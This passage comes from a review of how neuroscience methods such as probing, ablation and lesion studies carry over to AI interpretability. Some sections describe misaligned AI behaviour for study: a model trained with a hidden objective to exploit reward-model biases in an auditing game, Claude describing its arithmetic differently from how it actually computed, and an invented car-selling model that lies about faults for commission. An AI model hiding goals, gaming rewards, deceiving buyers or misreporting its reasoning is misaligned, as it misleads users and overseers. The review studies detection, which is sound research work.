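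Another problem is that a flexible classifier might learn to do the task itself instead of finding an answer that is already there. Language researchers therefore usually prefer simple probes, as *Pareto Probing* (2020) explains. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed also subtracting the probe's accuracy on a control version of the task from its accuracy on the real one. If a probe scores 95 per cent on the real task and 90 per cent on the control, most of its success may reflect what the probe itself can learn. Neither precaution shows whether the rest of the system uses the information.

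### Information that predicts behaviour

An experimenter can combine voxels in ways that no neuron in the brain does. *Decoding the Brain* argues that decodability therefore doesn't show that information is in a form the brain uses, or even could use, and that linking decoding to behaviour gives better evidence that the brain uses the information. For example, if the brain uses the shape information in an area to tell shapes apart, a classifier reading that area should do better on trials that the person gets right. Williams and colleagues tested this in 2007 and found some of the first evidence that behaviour doesn't depend on all the information that can be decoded.

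Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, used a more detailed test. A linear classifier draws a boundary through activation space, and images near the boundary are hard for it to classify. If the brain decides in a similar way, people should take longer to categorise those images. The researchers trained classifiers on small clusters of neighbouring voxels throughout the scanned area, then checked whether each image's distance from the boundary predicted people's reaction times.

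They analysed two sets of scans, each from 15 people, who saw 92 images in one experiment and 118 in the other. Other people, recruited online, categorised the same images as fast as they could. The table counts the voxels at the centres of clusters that passed each test:

| Distinction | Category decodable | Reaction times predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first experiment | 11,745 | 6,410 |
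| Animate or inanimate, second experiment | 8,824 | 2,015 |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 |
| Food or not food | 1,092 | 154 |

Reaction times were predictable for at most one side of the distinction, such as animate but not inanimate objects. For animate objects, the share of voxels that predicted reaction times rose along the pathway from early visual areas to the areas that recognise objects. In the second experiment, the researchers also decoded animacy from the prefrontal cortex, but found no evidence there of a link to reaction times.

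The gap between the two columns probably overstates how much information goes unused. The second experiment had only 27 animate images, which is few for a correlation, and a cluster that falls short of significance may still have a real effect. Grootswagers and colleagues also note that the brain might combine information over larger areas than their clusters, or use it for another task. A correlation also doesn't prove that the brain uses the information. Colourful objects, for example, might be easier both for people to recognise and for the classifier to categorise. Grootswagers and colleagues conclude only that some of the decodable information is in a suitable form for the decision, and that a causal test would have to disrupt it.

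### Information that a network never needed

Researchers can control what an artificial network needs to learn. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some on ordinary sentence pairs and others only on pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense. Tense couldn't help the second group, because it never varied. The researchers then trained a probe on each network to distinguish past from present tense.

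In the simplest type of network, which adds up the representations of the words in a sentence, the probe was right 82.4 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 82.2 per cent after training on past-tense sentences alone. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Three more complex types gave similar results, as did probes for whether the subject or object of a sentence was singular.

Much of this information came from the word representations, which the researchers had taken from an earlier model. When they started from random word representations instead, accuracy on tense dropped to between 60 and 64 per cent, but whether tense had varied in training still made almost no difference.

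They also built an artificial task in which networks had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. In half of the strings, they inserted a *c* at a random later position, where it was irrelevant to the answer. Probes could still detect the *c* well above chance, though less well in smaller networks, perhaps because these have less room for irrelevant information.

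The experiment shows that the probe's accuracy would be about the same whether or not the network used tense, so researchers can't infer from a probe's accuracy which information a network relies on. The experiment doesn't show that an ordinarily trained network ignores tense, and none of these networks was a transformer.

### Removing the information

A more direct test is to remove the information and see whether the network's output changes. If a probe reads a property along a direction *w* of length 1, the simplest way to remove it is

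*x*′ = *x* − (*w* · *x*)*w*,

which subtracts the part of the activation *x* that lies along *w*. In the example with faces and houses, *w* is (0.71, −0.71), and both (3, 1) and (1, 3) become (2, 2). No later layer can tell them apart from these two numbers. In a real network other directions may carry the same property, so researchers train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and continue until linear probes do no better than guessing.

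In 2021, Elazar and colleagues applied this idea to a language model and called the method amnesic probing. Hu and colleagues report that a probe's accuracy in reading a property did not necessarily match the property's importance to the model's behaviour.

Ravichander and colleagues argue that if a network does its task as well after a property is removed, it doesn't need the property, but that a drop in performance doesn't prove that it does. Suppose past-tense sentences also tend to be longer, and the direction that a probe finds for tense partly reflects length. Removing that direction will harm a network that uses length but not tense. Comparing the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions would show whether the chosen directions matter more than most, but it wouldn't show whether the damage came from losing tense or length.

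Even the more informative outcome supports a conclusion only if the property was completely removed. A property that no linear probe can read from the activations might still be encoded nonlinearly, for example as the XOR of two units, and a later layer could recover it. Ravichander and colleagues tried to suppress a property during training and did not fully succeed.

### From damage to function

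Neurologists have long inferred what brain areas do from the abilities patients lose after injury. Suppose damage to area A lowers a patient's accuracy at naming tools from 90 to 60 per cent but leaves face recognition at 90. Area A might be specialised for tools, or naming tools might be harder than recognising faces, in which case damage almost anywhere could affect it first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a second case, in which damage to another area, B, impairs face recognition but spares tool naming. A difference in difficulty can't explain both results, which together are called a double dissociation.

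Researchers can use the same design in a network by ablating two sets of units in turn and testing both abilities each time. A double dissociation is good evidence that two abilities depend on different parts, but it is little evidence of what those parts do. The two aerials in Lazebnik's radio, for example, would show a perfect double dissociation, but his biologists never learned what an aerial does.

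The result can also depend on how a researcher disables a part. Hu and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Otchy and colleagues disabled a brain region involved in song in zebra finches. Temporarily silencing the region disrupted the birds' singing immediately. Permanently destroying it also impaired singing at first, but the singing then recovered. A researcher who examined only the recovered birds might conclude that the region plays no part in song, although the silencing result alone would lead to the conclusion that it is essential.

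This happens because sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that normally receive the region's signals, while after a permanent lesion these circuits have time to recover. The immediate effect of silencing therefore seems to exaggerate what the region itself contributes, though recovery doesn't prove that the region did nothing in a healthy bird.

Ablation in a network can mislead in a similar way. Suppose unit *u* always outputs about 5, unit *v* varies between 0 and 1, and the next layer computes ReLU(*u* + *v* − 5). Normally the result is about *v*. If a researcher sets *u* to zero, the sum is always negative, so the output is always zero and all information about *v* is lost. Unit *u* only kept the next unit in its working range, but the researcher could easily conclude that it carried the information. Fixing *u* at its average of 5 instead would leave the output almost unchanged.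 An ablation score therefore depends on what replaces the ablated part. Unlike the finch, the network will not adapt to the change over time, because its weights are fixed.

### Networks that compensate at once

A language model can compensate for a removed component even though its weights are fixed. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that removing seemingly important components may barely change a model's output, because other components make up for the loss. They called this the hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda studied such self-repair in 2024 by removing attention heads, the components of a transformer that copy information from one token's position to another's. According to Hu and colleagues, they found that later components only partly compensate for a missing head, and that the amount of compensation varies from input to input.

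Suppose a head adds 2 points to the model's score for the correct next word, and a later head adds 0.5. When a researcher removes the first head, the later one adds 1.7 instead. The total drops by only 0.8, so self-repair has hidden 60 per cent of the first head's contribution. Removing only the later head lowers the total by 0.5. Removing both lowers it by 2.5, nearly twice the sum of the separate losses, which shows that one head can partly compensate for the loss of the other.

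Self-repair only partly resembles what happened in the finches, which recovered over time. The model compensates while it processes the same input, using connections that existed before the ablation. Ablation can make a component look less important than it is, because of self-repair, or more important, as the immediate effect did for the region in the finches.

Li and colleagues ran a closer parallel in which they silenced one or both sides of a mouse's motor planning area. When they silenced one side, it recovered, which ruled out two explanations. If each side had kept its own copy of the planned movement without exchanging anything with the other, the silenced side would not have regained its copy during the wait before the movement. If neither side could hold the plan without the other, silencing one would have erased the plan from both.

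A third area is unlikely to have restored the plan, because the plan did not return when the researchers silenced both sides. The exception would be a third area that also loses the plan without signals from the other two. No single perturbation could have ruled out all these alternatives. The researchers also measured activity, not just behaviour, after each perturbation, so they could see where the plan had survived. Interpretability researchers can do this more thoroughly by ablating combinations of heads and recording how every later component changes.

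### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. Using an analysis common at the time, they found voxels in the salmon whose activity seemed to follow the task.

The error was to test every voxel separately without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a one in a thousand chance of a false positive, about 50 of 50,000 voxels will appear active even when nothing is happening. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of any false positive by the number of tests. To keep the overall risk at 5 per cent, each voxel would have to pass a threshold of one in a million. When Bennett's group corrected for multiple comparisons, the salmon's active regions disappeared.

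Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Go Figure* that this was the paper's only message, but that people often cite it as proof that brain scans are unreliable. They partly blame the paper's single figure, which shows the salmon's results before correction but not after. The original data are lost, so they scanned another dead salmon, this time showing it a flashing checkerboard, and again found active voxels that disappeared after correction.

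*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) uses the story to argue for a broader standard. Its equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If a method explains this network in much the same way as a trained one, the explanation can't be evidence of what training produced. Heap and colleagues showed that sparse autoencoders can fail this test.

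Their first example is close to the original. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights, then correlated the principal components of every layer with whether each review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, as one test in 20 will by chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove most or all of them.

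Probes trained on the random network also did better than guessing, but here the analogy with the salmon is looser than the name suggests. The salmon's activity was noise, whereas a random network does carry information about its input. Each word starts as its own random list of numbers, so the average over a sentence still depends on which words it contains, and a probe can learn that the list for "awful" tends to go with bad reviews. This effect is real, so a correction for multiple comparisons can't remove it, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to training.

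Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing a trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. If *B* is the number of random networks and *k* is how many of them score at least as well as the trained one, the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

The researchers applied the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks each time. That many networks allows a p-value as low as about 0.01, and 20 would be enough to get below 0.05.

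For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks. For the latitude and longitude of places, the researchers used a small language model from the Pythia family and randomised its layers but kept its learned word representations. These representations alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and about 38 per cent after passing through the random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training the layers had added something, but much of the geographic information was already in the representations of the names.

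A layer that fails this test may still contain the information. Méloux and colleagues make this point about parts of speech, which a probe can largely read from the individual words. Passing the test also doesn't show that the model uses the information. For example, Ravichander's group trained networks only on the past tense, and these might well pass a test for tense because of the word representations they started with.

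They call the comparison with random networks "a low bar" and use a tiny network to show a problem it leaves unresolved. The input is 0 or 1. Units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A common way to test a proposed circuit is to ablate everything outside it and check that the output stays the same. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B both pass. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't settle which is right, because the two are equally simple.

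A researcher can show that both A and B matter by setting each to 1 in turn while the input is 0. Setting A to 1 changes the output to 1, which could not happen if only B mattered, and setting B to 1 likewise rules out the circuit with only A. This test is easy here because the researcher knows where the two pathways are. In a large network, a backup may matter only for some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it.

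## Do these critiques hold for large language models?

Jonas and Kording could record every transistor in their chip, but neuroscience's standard analyses still did not lead them to its adders. Anyone who has a language model's weights has the same complete access, so access alone is no reason to expect better results. A model may even be harder to understand in one respect, because engineers designed the chip in modules that an analysis could look for, while training only has to reduce a model's error and may not produce distinct modules.

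### Understanding the recipe instead of the result

Two years after the chip study, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) made a related argument about trained networks in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They think people understand such a network best through its objective, architecture and learning rule, which fit on a few pages. They suggest that neuroscientists should likewise study how brains develop and learn.

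Their argument depends on how far a skill can be compressed. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for the board game Go, and any small set leaves out much of what a strong player uses. Recognising objects seems to be more like Go. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, which nobody could work out from a general principle. A network with that much knowledge of the world has to store it, so a short description can't perform as well as the network does.

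This is a good argument against a short description of a whole network, but researchers rarely need one. Someone studying how a model finds the capital of Texas can ignore how it processes text about balloons. The recipe of objective, architecture and learning rule also leaves out much of what safety researchers want to know. The copies of BERT that Ding's group fine-tuned differed only in their fine-tuning run, yet some handled misleading sentence pairs far better than others. Someone who knew only the recipe could not predict which copies would fail.

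Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) are more critical in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. A large model's weights can take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph without losing the rare cases that no simple rule covers. The risks often lie in those cases. A short explanation that is right about 99.9 per cent of a million requests is wrong about 1,000 of them, which may include the dangerous ones.

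They also think the field has a poor record. One of their examples is a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, the researchers found a group of neurons that seemed to be involved in one task, but they did less well when the task's format changed slightly. In a 2021 study of BERT, the sentences that most activated a neuron had an obvious theme, but it disappeared when the researchers used a different collection of text.

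These failures are real, but they do not fully support Hendrycks and Hiscott's conclusion that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Their May 2025 essay does not discuss the work on Claude that Anthropic had published in March. They recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop, but it also has trouble with unusual cases. For example, its immorality detector gave false alarms on harmless text.

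### Tracing one computation

Experiments on a language model can be far more selective than those on the chip, which relied on video games. A researcher can write a prompt that requires one particular computation, then change a single word and run it again. She can also change any activation exactly and see the effect within seconds, so she can quickly rule out a wrong hypothesis.

Anthropic's circuit tracing method (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*) makes good use of these advantages. Each layer of a transformer usually has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, predicts the MLP's output from its input using a few active features. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the output of every later MLP.

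The researchers substitute these features for the MLPs to get a replacement model that is easier to interpret. For each prompt, they copy the original model's attention patterns and add error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The replacement's activations then match the original's exactly on that prompt. With attention fixed, the effects of features on one another simply add up:

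contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* = *a* × *w*,

where *a* is how active *s* is and *w* is the weight from *s* to *t*. Suppose a "Texas" feature is active at 2 with a weight of 0.3 to a "say Austin" feature, and a "say a capital" feature is active at 1.5 with a weight of 0.4. Each contributes 0.6. If an error term contributes −0.1, the total input to "say Austin" is 1.1, and the researchers can account for all of it except the error. They draw the features and their contributions as an attribution graph, remove the unimportant parts and group similar features by hand.

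In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have done so using a memorised link between the two cities, or by first inferring that Dallas is in Texas. The graph showed both a direct connection from Dallas to Austin and a path through features for Texas.

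To check the path through Texas, the researchers changed features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for saying a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened those for saying a capital but hardly affected the Texas features. This double dissociation is more informative than most because the graph had predicted which later features would change. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features, found using a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, this swap should not have produced California's capital.

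They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used only the last digits to compute that it ended in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which did not match the computation they had traced.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active outside explicit arithmetic problems. In one example, a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year, 1995. The volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal was founded ends in 9. When the researchers swapped in a feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. They had thus found the same adding mechanism in a text where they might never have thought to look for it.

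Addition is also one of the few cases where the researchers could check a feature's label against every relevant input. When they tested all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they found numerous mistakes in labels they had based on example texts alone. For instance, they had thought that a feature for adding a 6 and a 9 represented any sum that ends in 5. Nobody can write out every possible harmful request, so similar mistakes about a feature for refusing them would be much harder to catch.

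### What the traces leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does on each prompt.

One reason the method fails is that it treats attention patterns as fixed. The researchers asked Claude what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature active on the correct option, but not how it had recognised that option as correct, because attention carried out that step. In another prompt, someone asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its origin.

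The replacement model can also work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a smaller, 18-layer model. Without the corrections for each prompt, the largest replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50 per cent of test prompts, though the test was harder because they had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident. With the corrections, the two models' outputs are identical, but the models can still react differently to a change. When the researchers made the same change to both, the effects one layer later were fairly similar (a cosine of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

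Even the intervention experiments are not all independent tests of the graph. The researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects before that layer must agree with the graph. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's output, such as the switch to "Sacramento". That change is good evidence that the Texas features matter, but not that every arrow in the graph is right.

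Because of these gaps, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model contains some dangerous mechanism, and that an audit would detect it a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to 43 per cent. A positive finding would be far more useful, since in this example it would prove that the mechanism is present.

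### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can judge these methods better when they already know the mechanism. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes testing neuroscience's tools on trained networks, which resemble brains more than a microprocessor does. However, she considers it an advantage that nobody knows how these networks work. Researchers who know the answer may steer their analysis towards it, and systems built for testing tend to contain the tidy mechanisms they expect. She proposes using a tool to form a hypothesis, then testing that hypothesis with a new experiment on the same network.

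Lindsey's group did much the same when they replaced Texas with California. But an experiment can rule out a wrong explanation only if that explanation predicts a different result, so tests with known answers are still useful.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested the methods neuroscientists use to decide which artificial network best resembles part of the brain. They replaced brain recordings with responses from known networks, then checked whether the standard comparisons, including linear prediction and CKA, identified the right network. Success varied widely and depended on which images they used. The scores were also of limited use for identifying broader features of a network's design, so a network that predicts brain activity well may still have the wrong architecture.

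Researchers can test interpretability methods on transformers built to contain known circuits. Tracr, a tool that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, turns a short program into a transformer's weights. Its users know the circuit exactly, but the weights look unlike those that training produces. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers, has more realistic weights because its networks were trained to follow chosen circuits. Lindsay's objection applies to both approaches, because someone had to write down each circuit first. Failure on these transformers counts against a method, but a method that succeeds may still miss mechanisms that nobody would think to write down.

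Transcoders can fail even on a very simple network. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a network that computes the absolute value of each input separately:

*yᵢ* = ReLU(*xᵢ*) + ReLU(−*xᵢ*).

A transcoder trained on random inputs recovered almost exactly these terms. Olah then put repeated copies of one input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, in the transcoder's training data. The transcoder learned a feature that responded to this input, although the original network does not treat it specially.

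A feature of this kind might compute ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2) and add the result to all three outputs. For the repeated input, it correctly gives 1, 1 and 1, and it has a lower sparsity penalty because only one feature is active instead of three. But if *x*₁ falls to 0.9, the original network gives 0.9, 1 and 1, whereas this feature gives 0.9 for all three. A researcher who looked only at the repeated input would conclude that the network had memorised it.

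Olah largely removed the false feature by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's outputs change when each input changes slightly. He calls the work very preliminary and doesn't expect matching these changes perfectly to be desirable in a real model, where superposition would affect the measurements. Still, the example shows that a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output with a mechanism the layer doesn't use.

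*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a small logical network with a known circuit, cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a computation of several steps as a sum of single steps. Common sparsity penalties encourage this. Ameisen and colleagues had seen a possible case in a prompt about Copenhagen, where the cross-layer version collapsed a chain of seven steps that ordinary transcoders showed. This bias would tend to hide intermediate steps, so it doesn't undermine the evidence that Claude used Texas as one, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

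### One network with 85 perfect circuits

Even when we know what function a network computes, there can be more than one explanation of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. They kept it this small so they could test every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer for every test input.

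Then they tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. XOR can be constructed in several ways, such as "*a* or *b*, but not both" and "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for units that could hold their intermediate results. To test a match, they copied those units' activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. This resembles the experiment that swapped Texas for California. In total, 159 matches passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

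These totals may overstate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. But keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. The median number of circuit interpretations also rose with network size, from 38 with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which perform many tasks with the same weights. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear must show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

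### A repair test for language models

The nearest equivalent of Lazebnik's broken radio for a language model is an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and other teams try to work out what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025. They trained a model to give answers that reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, would score highly. The model learned to exploit these networks' supposed biases, including some that its own training had never rewarded.

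Three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective. All three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies. Some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but teams also searched the training data and tested the model's behaviour. The game is therefore better evidence that access to the weights and training data helps than that anyone needed to look inside the model.

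Lindsey and colleagues traced the computations of a model with the same kind of hidden goal. One supposed bias was that reward models rate recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features that represent the biases of reward models were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, whatever the topic. Suppressing these features changed the answer to "vegetables". However, most of the support for "chocolate" came from other features related to recipes, so the model seemed to have learned the habit separately as well. The researchers knew the hidden goal in advance, so their study shows what an explanation of the flaw could look like but doesn't show that they would have found the flaw without that knowledge.

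The auditing game is a better test than the radio thought experiment in one way, because the teams had to find the flaw rather than imagine how others would look for it. But it tests diagnosis more than repair. The researchers also deliberately trained the model to have the flaw, and a flaw that arises during ordinary training might leave fewer traces.

Auditors of a commercial model would also face requests worded in many different ways. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which features for growing a pathogen are prominent for one sentence, but a reworded version activates features for workplace culture instead. An auditor who relied on those features would block the first request and allow the second. Across five families of small models, replacing one word with a synonym left roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 most active features in place,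 depending on the model and tool. Rewriting the whole sentence left roughly 5 to 14.

Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. In the researchers' tests on GPT-2, replacing a single word with a synonym changed the predicted next word 21 per cent of the time. A synonym can also change a sentence's meaning, in which case different features should be active. So these results don't show that the features were wrong, but they do show that it is dangerous to approve a request because a familiar warning feature is absent.

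### Judging methods by what they are good for

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) describes an awkward time for the field, in which successes are multiplying but researchers are used to scepticism and even dismissal. One response is to stop looking for a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest this may be acceptable if an explanation lets people predict and control what a model does. Two explanations that do so equally well could then both be useful, even if they describe incompatible mechanisms.

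Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers have moved in this direction. In December 2025, some months after giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, they announced a broader turn to what they called pragmatic interpretability. They would start from practical safety problems, try simple methods first, and measure progress on tasks whose results anyone could check, instead of trying to reverse engineer whole models.

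Under this standard, a probe that catches most harmful requests is useful even if nobody knows how the model represents harm. The standard also makes failure easier to recognise than an attractive picture of a circuit does. But a task tests only what its designers thought to measure. A probe might do well on every known kind of harmful request and miss a new one. To predict when that will happen, researchers would need to know something about what the probe detects.

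## What do neuroscientists and AI safety researchers now ask of each other?

In March 2026, Chris Olah gave a keynote at Cosyne, an annual conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and asked the audience to help him understand language models. The meeting drew 1,366 people to Lisbon, and Olah spoke by video. He asked the organisers not to post the talk online, so this account relies on *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, which one attendee wrote about a month later, partly from notes taken in the dark.

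As the attendee recalls, Olah began with his fears about AI, including the new weapons and authoritarian governments it would make possible. He said there were "two to three years" to influence AI's impact, though the attendee can't remember what he expected after that. He then gave neuroscientists two reasons to work on language models: brains and models both have neurons, and models are easier to study, so researchers who can't understand a model probably can't understand a brain either.

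The attendee accepts both reasons, but the second is open to doubt. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* suggests that brains may learn by more local rules than artificial networks do, which could make them more modular. If so, some functions might be easier to match to parts in a brain, even though researchers have poorer access to it.

The talk seems to have been poorly received. The audience applauded an openly antagonistic question, and people posted memes in the conference chat. The attendee thinks Olah misjudged his audience, because scientists who care about intelligent systems of any kind have mostly gone into AI research, where there is more money, while those who want to understand animals and brains have stayed. Cosyne's (2025) call for abstracts gave the meeting's purpose as understanding "how neural systems function". The argument wasn't new at Cosyne.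 The conference held a panel on neuroscience and AI in 2024, recorded in Brain Inspired's *COSYNE 2024 Neuro-AI Panel* (2024), and even two of Cosyne's co-founders, Tony Zador and Alex Pouget, held different views.

### Advice from people who study brains

Some neuroscientists had already offered interpretability researchers help in published work. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that these researchers often find one part of a model that affects a behaviour and treat it as the whole mechanism. The paper cites a study showing that researchers can locate the layers that carry a fact and still fail to edit it there.

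Their remedy is a version of Marr's levels with an extra one for basic operations, which they apply to factual recall. At the computational level, the task is to take a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", and return whatever completes the fact. At the algorithmic level, one candidate procedure adds up scores for possible answers. Suppose "France" adds 2 points each to "Paris" and "euro", while "capital" adds 1 point each to "Paris" and "London". The procedure returns "Paris", which has the highest total at 3 points. The basic operation could be a memory that outputs a stored value whenever its key matches the input, and the implementation would be the layers that contain this memory. Each level restricts the others, since an algorithm can't be right if the layers can't run it.

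Vilas and colleagues also want *severe tests*, which a wrong explanation would probably fail. Suppose an explanation has an even chance of being right, and a right one always passes. A pass raises that chance to only 56 per cent if wrong explanations pass 80 per cent of the time, but to 91 per cent if they pass 10 per cent of the time. Many steering experiments may be closer to the 80 per cent case, because different explanations predict that adding a vector will change the output.

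*Multilevel Interpretability* uses the same levels but says more about methods. Its main example is deception, and it finds that interpretability researchers have mostly asked which circuits are responsible. They have spent less time on the computational level, which involves specifying what counts as deception by a model and when it happens. They can't infer this from the training objective. Image classifiers trained to recognise objects, for example, often rely on texture instead of shape.

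*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, matches ten families of neuroscience methods with counterparts in interpretability. It concedes, however, that interpretability researchers may already have absorbed many of the insights. Much of neuroscience's toolkit is designed for noisy, partial recordings, a problem researchers don't face with a model's activations. The roadmap's remaining suggestions include methods from connectomics, more analysis of dynamics, and networks made easier to interpret by building them from modules or giving their units positions in space.

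### Does this feature detect deception?

Hu and colleagues propose rules of inference rather than more tools, consisting of five principles and a "principle zero" about measurement. An invented case shows how demanding these are. A language model sells used cars, and its private notes state whether a car's gearbox is faulty and whether the model earns a commission. A researcher finds a sparse-autoencoder feature that is active when the model stands to earn a commission and tells a buyer that a faulty gearbox is fine, but inactive when the model talks about sound cars with no commission. She claims the feature detects deception.

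Under principle zero, she checks how much of this result comes from her method. She retrains the autoencoder from another starting point, changes the threshold for "active" and has someone else label the conversations. If the feature disappears, the original result may have been due more to the autoencoder than to lying.

She then treats the choice of a single feature as a hypothesis, which is principle one. Suppose the feature catches 70 per cent of lies in new conversations, while a linear probe on the whole layer catches 95 per cent with no more false alarms. Then much of the information is outside the feature, and the population may be better to study.

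Principle two separates information that a model represents from information that it uses. So far, the feature could be tracking lies, commissions or faulty gearboxes, because all three occurred together. Three further conversations can distinguish them:

| Conversation | If it tracks lies | If it tracks commissions | If it tracks faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, faulty gearbox, model admits the fault | Quiet | Active | Active |
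| No commission, faulty gearbox, model says it is fine | Active | Quiet | Active |
| Commission, sound gearbox, model says it is faulty | Active | Active | Quiet |

She also needs conversations in which the notes are wrong, so that the model gives a false answer without lying. Even if the feature passes all these tests, the model might never use it, so she removes it and looks for changes in later layers as well as in the answers, because other components may compensate for its removal.

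If the model now admits faults, the feature is causally relevant, but principle three requires her to find its role. It might promote lies, or it might only promote reassuring answers. To find out, she activates it in a conversation about a car with no faults. A feature that promotes lies should make the model say that the gearbox is faulty, while one that promotes reassurance should make it say that the gearbox is fine. In both cases, the model's representation of what its notes say should stay the same. Either result would also count against saying that the feature "detects" lies, because a detector would register a lie without helping to cause it.

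The fourth principle is about how the roles fit together. The model may use one route for lies told to earn a commission and another for lies a user has ordered, and removing the feature might block only the first. The researcher would have to disrupt the routes separately and together and measure what happens in between, much as Li's group did when they silenced one or both sides of a mouse's motor planning area.

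Finally, under principle five, she looks for what stays the same across other topics, retrained copies and larger models. A second model might lack the feature but still produce a lie through the same sequence of steps. That sequence would then be the better explanation, and she would return to principle one to study it. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms can persist while the components carrying them out change.

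They don't expect one study to cover every principle or to follow this order. But they give no rule for how much evidence is enough at each step, and requiring severe tests would help. They also derive the principles from past cases and don't test whether researchers who follow them make fewer mistakes.

### What neuroscientists can take back

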